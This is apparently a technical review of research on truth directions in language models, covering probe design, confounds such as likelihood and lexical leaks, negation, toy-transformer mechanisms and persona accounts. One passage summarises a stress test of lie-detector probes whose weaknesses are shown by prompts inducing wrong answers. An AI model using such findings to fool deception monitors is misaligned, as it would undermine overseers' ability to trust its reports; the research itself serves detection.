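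Vicidomini argues that ending the sentences with a full stop keeps the identity of the answer word out of the difference between them, but this is true only at the embeddings, because attention can copy "star" or "planet" to the full stop in any later layer. In all 14 models, the attention output at the best layer separated true from false better than the feed-forward output did (0.845 against 0.734 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Since only attention can bring information to the full stop, we would expect this result whether attention brings a judgement of truth or a copy of the answer word.

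Results from larger models give some reason to read activations at the full stop anyway. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2 activations at the last word of each statement, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. They also tested which activations affect the model's answer when a prompt asks it to label a statement as true or false. They replaced activations from "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with those from the same sentence about Toronto. In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing them at the last word or at the punctuation after it pushed the answer towards "TRUE". Both positions therefore hold information that the model uses for this task.

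Including or omitting the full stop also changes the truth direction itself. In Vicidomini's comparison, the axes with and without it had a cosine similarity of 0.474 (an angle of about 62 degrees). Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different truth directions if only one included the full stop.

### Which facts the sentences test

A pair about the capital of France tests a fact that most language models have learned. A pair about the native language of a minor historical figure may test a fact that a small model never learned. Vicidomini compared three sets of pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

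| Pairs | Number | Single axis (AUC) | Full probe (AUC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The well-known facts include capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

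Vicidomini measured a know-rate to estimate how much of CounterFact Qwen2.5-1.5B has learned. The model completed each prompt with at most eight tokens, choosing the most likely token each time, and a fact counted as known if the true answer appeared in the completion. By this measure, 64 of 200 facts (32%) counted as known. The real figure is probably higher, because a model can have learned a fact and still continue the sentence in another way.

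We would expect the fall from 0.938 to 0.792 if the model represents truth mainly for facts it knows. But the two sets also differ in topic and number of pairs, and people chose the well-known facts by hand. Comparing known and unknown facts within the same relation would avoid these differences.

Vicidomini also concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less, because the gap grows from 0.051 to 0.062. This increase is too small to support the claim, since the preprint estimates the sampling error of a single AUC with 250 pairs at about 0.022.

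The gap between the full probe and the single axis is much larger on the mixed set, at 0.203. Vicidomini attributes it mainly to mixing different kinds of facts, which a single axis has to fit together. However, the axis reached only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, and the preprint gives no full-probe score for that dataset, so the gap might be just as large without any mixing. Many correct answers in TruthfulQA deny a misconception, so a full probe may also pick up differences in style.

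The other models show how much results vary on the same 250 CounterFact pairs:

| Model | Know-rate | Single axis (AUC) | Full probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31% | 0.748 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
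| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |

The know-rate predicts the probe's score poorly. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have nearly the same know-rate, but their full-probe scores differ by 0.21. Vicidomini warns against comparing know-rates between families, because models phrase completions differently. He claims only that the gap shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises. In the published figures, only the two Llama-3.2 models fit this pattern. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the know-rate rises but the gap grows slightly, and the Gemma and Granite models also contradict the pattern.

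Results also vary between relations, which an average over the whole dataset doesn't show. Vicidomini fitted a separate axis for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as native language or continent. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of these axes separated true from false with an AUC above 0.6, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2B.

One relation can also dominate a truth axis fitted to several. In an earlier set of statements covering eight relations, written without final full stops, the overall axis for a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis for continents. The continent axis pointed the opposite way from the axes for languages, so the overall axis would tend to rank false statements about languages above true ones. An apparently general truth direction may mostly reflect whichever relation produces the largest and most consistent differences.

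### Affirmative and negated sentences

Adding "not" turns "The Sun is a star" from true to false and "The Sun is a planet" from false to true. Vicidomini fitted a direction on affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on held-out facts. The AUC was 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones.

An AUC of 0.079 on the negated sentences means that a random false sentence scores above a random true one about 92% of the time. A direction that could not separate them would have an AUC of about 0.5, so this direction separates true from false negated sentences quite well, but in the opposite order.

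Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They model the activation for a statement about topic i as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic. The label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

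For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P. For negated statements, it is proportional to t_G − t_P. A probe fitted on affirmative statements points along the first of these, and we can see how it ranks negated statements by projecting the second onto it:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe scores true negated statements higher than false ones on average. If they are equally long, the two averages are the same, and if t_P is longer, the false statements score higher. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G if the two are at right angles.

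Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by least squares in several models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUC of 0.98. Vicidomini's version of this direction reached 0.954 on negated sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the account also works at a scale close to GPT-2's.

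The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had AUCs near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they began to work on both. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction explained more by layer 16.

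Bürger and colleagues had used layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles later on, and finally in the same direction, which are the three cases in the equation above.

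The reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B comes from layer 14 of 28, which Vicidomini chose by its score on affirmative sentences. That choice could miss a later layer that handles both affirmative and negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues report that probes carried over well between affirmative and negated city statements in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. A reversal in one layer of GPT-2 would therefore not show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

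Adding negated sentences to the training data solves the problem for some methods, such as the mean difference, but not for others, such as the paired axis. Suppose the general truth direction t_G is (1, 0) and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is (0, 1.6). An affirmative pair then has the difference (2, 3.2), and a negated pair has (2, −3.2). The mean difference is (2, 0), which lies along t_G. The paired axis maximises the sum of the squared projections of these differences, which is 8 along the first dimension and about 20.5 along the second, so it lies along t_P. Vicidomini found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the paired axis from mixed pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

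### Truth against plausibility

"The city of Paris is in France" is true and very likely as text, while "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false and unlikely. A probe that tracks the probability the model assigns to the text would rank this pair correctly even if the model had no representation of truth.

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and probability go together in their datasets, using the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement:

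| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| City in a country | 0.85 |
| City not in a country | −0.63 |
| Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

When truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, a probe for probability would work almost as well as a probe for truth. The correlation is negative for negated statements because LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for probability would therefore reverse on negated statements, as Vicidomini's direction did in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The preprint does not control for likelihood, so a high AUC on its affirmative pairs could reflect truth, plausibility or both.

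As a control, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 texts that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on these texts can learn only about likelihood, so its score on factual statements shows how well likelihood alone separates true statements from false ones. Conversely, if a truth probe separates the likely endings from the unlikely ones, it is at least partly tracking likelihood. A version for GPT-2 would need GPT-2's own rankings, since the two models rank tokens differently.

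von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went further in September 2026 and built datasets in which truth and the alternative explanation point in opposite directions:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
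- For persona belief, the prompt gives the model a character with a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling it to express that belief.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded sometimes as an ordinary assistant and sometimes as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the original data, each false answer follows a character prompt and each true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can get every label right from the prompt alone. To remove this shortcut, they placed both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt. The table gives AUCs for four of the probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

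| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompt no longer reveals the label. The model and probe are the same, so the drop comes only from the change in the test set.

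The first two probes are trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements, both affirmative and negated, and they pass the likelihood test. This makes sense because truth and likelihood are positively correlated in one half of their training data and negatively correlated in the other. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn likelihood instead of truth. The first two probes almost completely reverse on compliance, which never conflicted with truth in their training data.

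The new probe's training data includes questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. Truth therefore already conflicts with likelihood and compliance in training, and von Klinski and colleagues say the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are expected. Its score of 0.976 on the character data is better evidence because its training data contains no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

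GPT-2 never learned to follow instructions, so the compliance test has little meaning for it. Likelihood is a more serious problem because GPT-2 learned only to predict likely text.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A dataset that labels statements only as true or false has no label for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added such statements by inventing names. "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true, while "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" refers to two places that don't exist. They made similar datasets about medicines and word meanings and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

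Researchers trained ordinary two-way probes on true and false statements, and had them label a statement "neither" when the score didn't clearly favour one answer. The probes often labelled statements about invented places true or false with high confidence, though we might expect these to score in the middle of the scale. They also gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence, before it had stated anything.

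Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a three-way probe on every token in a statement to detect separate "true", "false" and "neither" signals. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity of −1 and span one dimension. They were much less opposed than that, and spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions out of a maximum of 2.

They also shifted the models' activations along each direction and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer relative to a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the three-way probe's "true" direction and 0.155 for the mean difference. But Bürger and colleagues' method reached 0.411 without any invented statements in its training data, so most of the improvement over the mean difference doesn't depend on a third label.

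It is also uncertain what the "neither" signal represents. A probe may be detecting that an invented name like "Staakess" is unfamiliar, rather than that the model lacks information about the claim. Real but obscure places would make a better test. An ordinary dataset probably already contains many sentences about things a small model never learned. If GPT-2 learned nothing about the city of Bissau, a researcher can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but nothing in the model corresponds to that label. Such sentences add noise when the probe is trained and lower its score when it is tested.

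### The wording around the statement

Researchers can give the model a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France," or put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. Poulis and colleagues found that the probe directions for these two formats were almost orthogonal for simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the same kind of statement with the question added.

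Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the exact wording matters less than whether the prompt asks for a judgement. Adding nonsense words instead of a question also changed the direction, but by less.

Part of this effect probably comes from where each probe reads. The probe on the bare statement reads the full stop, while the other probe reads the colon after "Answer". Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop and got nearly the same result, so the punctuation mark isn't responsible. But when they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone doesn't explain the effect either. At the token after "Answer", the model is about to give a verdict, whereas at the end of a bare statement it only has to continue the text.

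Including a question can also make probes more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to city statements without a question, but their average AUC rose to 0.96 when a question was included. But questions didn't help with every task. Probes trained on simple facts still did badly on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The smaller Llama and Gemma models had the same limit.

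Unlike GPT-2, these models were trained to follow instructions. The question might still affect GPT-2, because web text often contains questions followed by answers. A direction found on bare statements in GPT-2 may not be the one the model would use to answer a question about them.

### How a leak can look like truth

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when every pair is minimal and every label is correct. Suppose a researcher lists 100 cities in twelve countries, and 45 of the cities are in France. Each city gets one true sentence and one false sentence, with the false country drawn at random from the other eleven. "France" then appears in 45 true sentences, but in only about five false ones, since about one in eleven of the 55 other cities draws it.

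| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Names France | 45 | 5 |
| Names another country | 55 | 95 |

A probe that answers "true" only when the word "France" appears gets 140 of the 200 sentences right (45 true and 95 false), so its accuracy is 70%, and its AUC is also 0.70. Vicidomini's paired axis could easily reflect this feature, because "France" appears in 50 of the 100 differences and each other country in only about 14.

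Several of the usual checks would not detect the problem. Held-out cities from the same list have the same imbalance, so the probe scores about 0.70 on them too. In a permutation test, "France" appears in the true sentence about half the time, so the AUC stays near 0.5 and 0.70 looks highly significant. With a final full stop, the AUC is at chance in the embedding layer and rises once attention has copied "France" to the full stop, which makes it look as if the model had worked out the answer.

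Negating the sentences doesn't resolve the question either, because the result looks much like the reversal that Bürger and colleagues explain with a polarity-sensitive truth direction. If the researcher adds "not" to every sentence, 45 of the sentences that name France become false and 5 become true, so the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

Vicidomini found an AUC of 0.534 at the embeddings, which is a rough measure of this kind of leak in CounterFact. It may underestimate the leak because it comes from a single axis across many relations. For example, "French" could be mostly true as a native language and mostly false as an official language, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

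Researchers can prevent individual words from revealing the label by using each city and country equally often in true and false sentences. For example, the true sentences "Lyon is in France" and "Kraków is in Poland" together contain the same words as the false sentences "Lyon is in Poland" and "Kraków is in France". A probe that only adds up a score for each word gives both pairs the same total, so it can't rank both true sentences above both false ones. A probe that does so needs information about which city goes with which country. That information could be a judgement that the sentence is true, or just a record that "Lyon" and "France" often occur together.

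## How could a small transformer come to separate true from false?

GPT-2 learns only to predict the next token, and its training data doesn't label sentences as true or false. If it learns to separate true statements from false ones, doing so must either help it predict text or be a by-product of something that does. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (October 2025), Shauli Ravfogel, Gilad Yehudai and colleagues work out one way this could happen. They analysed a transformer small enough to understand completely, then looked for similar behaviour in larger models.

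### Do falsehoods come in groups?

One explanation starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

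Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a collection of documents in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the false events were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same document were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

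The clustering is real, but it groups events that the text describes as not having happened, rather than false statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced these labels in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text, without using outside knowledge. In "The rebels did not capture the city", the capture is therefore labelled "certain-false" even if the sentence is true.

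The documents in *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) are the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about major events, including wars, hurricanes and concert tours, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. An article about a cancelled tour will mention several concerts that never took place, so the clustering may only reflect topic. The hypothesis is still plausible, since unreliable writers rarely stop at one false claim, but this test provides little support for it.

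### Four tokens and a hidden bit

To study the hypothesis without the complications of real text, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which every text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. If the subjects are countries and the attributes are capitals, a true text might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute g(x), so g(France) = Paris.

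With probability ρ, the truth rate, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random, for example "France Warsaw Japan Lima". One hidden bit, T, determines whether the whole text is true. T does not appear in the text, but a model that has memorised the capitals can nearly always infer it from the first pair.

Knowing T helps the model predict the last token. If the text is true, the model can predict "Tokyo" with certainty and has no loss. If it is false, all A attributes are equally likely and the loss is log A. A model that ignores T has to hedge by giving "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ over all the attributes. Its loss is then about −log ρ on true texts and log A − log(1 − ρ) on false ones. Averaged over both kinds of text, the extra loss from ignoring T is

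H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

In the limit of many attributes, the benefit of tracking truth is exactly the binary entropy of ρ, the fraction of texts that are true. It is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. The benefit is small when almost all text is true, but it disappears only when ρ is 0 or 1.

### How a true pair cancels out

The simplest model in the study has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. At each position, attention gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes.

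Every token has an input vector e and an output vector u. Adding u for "Paris" to the residual stream raises the score of "Paris" as the next token. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After training with 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, W had a clear structure, which Ravfogel and colleagues idealise as follows:

W e(x) = β₁ u(g(x)) − α₁ e(x)

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

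Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject that attribute y belongs to, and all four coefficients are positive. The first line means that "France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts its own input vector. The second line means that "Paris" subtracts the prediction of "Paris" and adds the input vector of "France".

With all four coefficients equal to 1, the two contributions add up to

ζ = [u(g(x)) − u(y)] + [e(g⁻¹(y)) − e(x)]

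The first bracket is the attribute that the subject predicts minus the one that actually appeared. For "France Paris" these are the same, so the bracket is zero. The second bracket is also zero, because the subject that "Paris" belongs to is the one in the text. For "France Warsaw", nothing cancels:

ζ = u(Paris) − u(Warsaw) + e(Poland) − e(France)

These are four vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the squared length of ζ is 4 for a false pair and 0 for a true one.

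Training produces this pattern because the model normalises vectors, dividing each one by its length. Since the result always has length 1, the model can raise the score of "Tokyo" either by strengthening the "Tokyo" component or by removing other components. After "France Paris Japan", anything left over from "France" makes the "Tokyo" component smaller once the vector is normalised. In true texts "Paris" always follows "France", so the model can learn to remove the leftover "France" component when it processes "Paris".

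Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large training steps are enough to create the pattern, up to negligible terms, in a version of the model without position vectors. The pattern forms even when ρ = 1 and the training data contains no false texts, so in this model the ability to detect falsehoods is a side effect of removing clutter after true statements.

### From length to direction

A linear probe can't measure length directly, since it only adds up weighted components. Normalisation turns the difference in length into one that a probe can detect. In the theorem's simplest case, the position vectors' own contributions through W cancel, and the full vector at the first attribute is

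v = e(y) + p₂ + ½ζ

Here p₂ is the position vector for the second token, and the ½ appears because attention averages over two tokens.

| | True pair | False pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of ζ | 0 | 4 |
| Squared length of v | 2 | 3 |
| Component of v along p₂ | 1 | 1 |
| The same component after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Before normalisation, the component along p₂ is 1 for every pair. Dividing by the length shrinks it more for false pairs, because their vectors are longer. A probe that reads this component with a threshold of 0.64 classifies every pair correctly. (The proof in the paper leaves out the ½ and so overstates the margin, but the separation holds either way.)

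The same direction works for every fact because the length of ζ doesn't depend on the subject or attribute. p₂ encodes only that the token is in second place, but it works as a truth direction because it is equally strong in every text before normalisation.

Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, because v is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Poland Warsaw" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France Warsaw" and "Poland Paris", so, as with the balanced sentences about Lyon and Kraków, no linear score can rank both true pairs above both false ones. Normalisation removes this constraint because it divides each vector by a length that depends on the pair.

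Other nonlinear steps could remove it too, including GPT-2's feed-forward layers, which this model lacks. The theorem shows that this layer needs normalisation, but a deeper transformer might separate true from false in another way.

The circuit also changes the model's next prediction. With the same coefficients and no position terms, "Tokyo" scores 0.27 after "France Paris Japan", and every other capital scores 0. After "France Warsaw Japan", "Tokyo" scores 0.24, but so does "Paris", because "Warsaw" did not cancel the prediction that "France" had added. The model is thus rightly less confident after a false statement. The best prediction would treat all capitals as equally likely, so the circuit provides only part of the possible benefit.

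### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained less restricted models with one to three attention layers. These learned their own embeddings and attention patterns but still had no feed-forward layers. The main experiment used a one-layer model of width 256 and data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. By a rough count, this model has 0.8 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small.

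The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the facts and predicted over 99% of attributes in true texts correctly, but it gave the memorised attribute just as high a probability in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false texts, which reduced its loss.

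Evidence from inside the model also fits the theory. The probe performed at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it. Along the main direction in which the embeddings varied, each subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's, so the two averaged close to zero.

The separation took longer to appear at higher truth rates, but it still appeared at 0.999. At exactly 1, it didn't appear, although it did in the simplest model. When all the text is true, a model that can change its attention learns to attend only to the current subject and ignore the first pair. False text therefore seems to matter in the more flexible model because it keeps the model attending to the first pair.

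Adding layers changed where the truth signal formed. In four of five runs with three layers, it was first readable at the first attribute, and a later layer copied it to the second subject.

To get closer to ordinary language, the researchers also trained models on English statements from CounterFact. These models had 2, 5 or 9 layers, a width of 256, two attention heads per layer, and feed-forward layers. Each text joined two statements that were both true or both false. The models again memorised the facts first, and by the end of training a probe on the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

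This shows that the theory's prediction holds with feed-forward layers and real sentences, if the text has the right structure. Because the researchers put the co-occurrence into the data themselves, the experiment can't show that ordinary web text has enough of it. Each model also learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would use the same direction for capitals, languages and professions.

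### Signs of the mechanism in pretrained models

The pretrained models in the study are larger than GPT-2. Ravfogel and colleagues tested how earlier true or false statements affect LLaMA3-8B's answer to a question about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. They then took the mean difference between the activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference to the activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false statements.

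The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts the first result. But a model could also lose confidence after false statements because it follows the pattern of its prompt, without having learned anything from unreliable web pages. The steering result suggests that the direction affects the answer, though the researchers don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size. Neither experiment tests whether LLaMA3-8B finds falsehoods by cancelling vectors and normalising the result.

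They also examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. Each text contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The probe's task was to classify those three as true or false. The entropy gap measures how much more uncertain the model's prediction of the last token was after false statements than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
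|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, because the entropy gap keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. The probe results fit that description poorly. By step 20,000, the model completed 75% as many facts as at the end of training, and the probe had made 77% of its final gain over chance. Memorisation and separation rose almost together, whereas in the small model separation came long after memorisation. The researchers suggest that this is because a real model is trained on new facts throughout.

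They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where the truth signal grew gradually over many layers. They present their circuit as one possible mechanism and don't claim that pretrained models use it.

GPT-2's design gives further reason for caution. The small models normalise the residual stream itself after each attention layer. GPT-2 instead normalises a copy of the stream before each attention or feed-forward sublayer, and leaves the stream itself unnormalised until after the last layer. A probe on GPT-2's residual stream could detect the difference in length only if a later sublayer read the normalised copy and added its output to the stream.

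The simplest model stores facts in its attention layer, but larger models may also store them in a different place. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that feed-forward layers were especially important for recall in GPT-2 XL. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that in its 14 newer small models, the feed-forward part one block after the best layer worked against the truth signal, an effect with no counterpart in an attention-only model.

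### When the usual answer is wrong

In the invented language, a subject's "true" attribute is the one that most often follows it. If web text repeated a misconception more often than its correction, the same circuit would classify the misconception as true and the correction as false.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether language models can tell what is true from what merely sounds true. Its prompts contain claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims are either common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance went up and down during training instead of improving steadily.

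The invented falsehoods are also random, so a model that detects one can't predict the next, whereas real falsehoods often follow from each other. If every false text instead used one consistent set of wrong capitals, tracking T would still lower the loss by H(ρ), because a model that had identified which set was in use could predict the last token perfectly. But it would then be tracking which of two sources a text came from, and only their frequencies would distinguish the true source from the false one.

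*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random and consistent errors in GPT-2-like models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Each mathematical problem in the training data appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and every error the generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

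The 86M model scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. Differences in length between the solutions accounted for the small gap below 50%. The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this dataset, but on a second one, models with at least 12 million parameters preferred them to solutions with random errors. With one false rule of a different kind, the 86M model still favored the correct solution, scoring 55.6%.

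The effects are modest, and Krestnikov withdrew several stronger claims from an earlier version of the paper. That version compared the correct solution with a single error, which makes any model look more accurate when the errors take many forms. The experiments also measure only the models' output, without probes. Still, they suggest that next-word prediction doesn't favour truth as such, and that a small model may treat a consistent false system much like a true one.

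### Truthful and untruthful speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had proposed that models learn to recognise kinds of speaker. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona", infer from a text whether its speaker fits that persona, and continue the text as that speaker would.

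Alpaca is an instruction-tuned LLaMA model much larger than GPT-2. A linear probe on its activations for the question alone predicted whether its answer would be truthful better than guessing did. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%. The activations therefore contained some information about truthfulness before the model answered.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated questions from the same benchmark. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, while fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 9.8%. They note that the questions share superficial patterns, and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with a margin of error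 of about 10 points on each figure. Much of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the style of its questions and answers.

A controlled experiment used a four-layer transformer of width 128, trained from scratch on equations. Each equation began with a token for the "agent" that wrote it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, some agents were mostly truthful with every operator and others mostly untruthful. In the other, each agent was truthful with a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

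The researchers trained probes at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and tested them on operators they hadn't been trained on. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful group. The model also applied an agent's habits to an operator that agent had not used in the training data, favouring the true meaning for a truthful agent and the false meaning for an untruthful one. It showed no such consistent pattern when the data lacked a truthful group.

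Other probes could recover both the true and the false answer at the equals sign, whichever kind of agent the equation named. For the most truthful agent, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79%. This suggests the model works out both answers and then selects one based on the speaker. However, the agent token directly identifies the speaker, which real text often doesn't do.

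The two accounts are compatible, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a simple way to make the persona idea precise. They differ mainly in the evidence available to the model. A text's style can reveal a persona before the text makes any claim. In the four-token language, all texts have the same style, so the model has to compare the first attribute with what it has memorised. Only that kind of comparison could separate "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan", because the two sentences are identical up to the country.

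If a model relies mainly on such comparisons, a probe should do much better after the answer than before it. On TruthfulQA, a probe on the last token of Alpaca's answer did only slightly better than one on the question alone, so most of what it detected was already present before Alpaca answered. That result favours the persona account on this benchmark, though it could also mean that some questions are more likely to lead Alpaca into a mistake.

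## Are these representations computed, or do they reflect surface statistics?

The toy transformer detects a false statement by comparing it with memorised facts, but it has memorised only which tokens usually follow which. Researchers would disagree about whether this is a representation of truth or surface statistics. That distinction comes from work on a board game.

### Othello without a board

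In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models merely memorise surface statistics or represent the process that produces their data. They define surface statistics as a long list of correlations that don't reflect a causal model of that process.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers, a width of 512 and roughly 25 million parameters. Each game in the training data was only a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules.

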